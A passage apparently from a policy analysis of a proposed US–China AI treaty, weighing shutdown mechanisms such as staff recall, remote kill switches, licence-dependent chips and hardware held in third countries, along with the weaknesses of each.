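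The shutdown would also let any member lawfully sabotage the project, because it could recall its staff just to stop a run it disliked. The members might lose months of very expensive work over a false alarm. Encryption would not help if someone had already made a secret copy, and any remote switch would attract hackers.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions as possible additions to their treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also put important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew. A host with that power could not promise the hardware complete immunity from seizure. The drafters would have to write an exception and decide who could invoke it, since a great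 power might press a small host to use it early.
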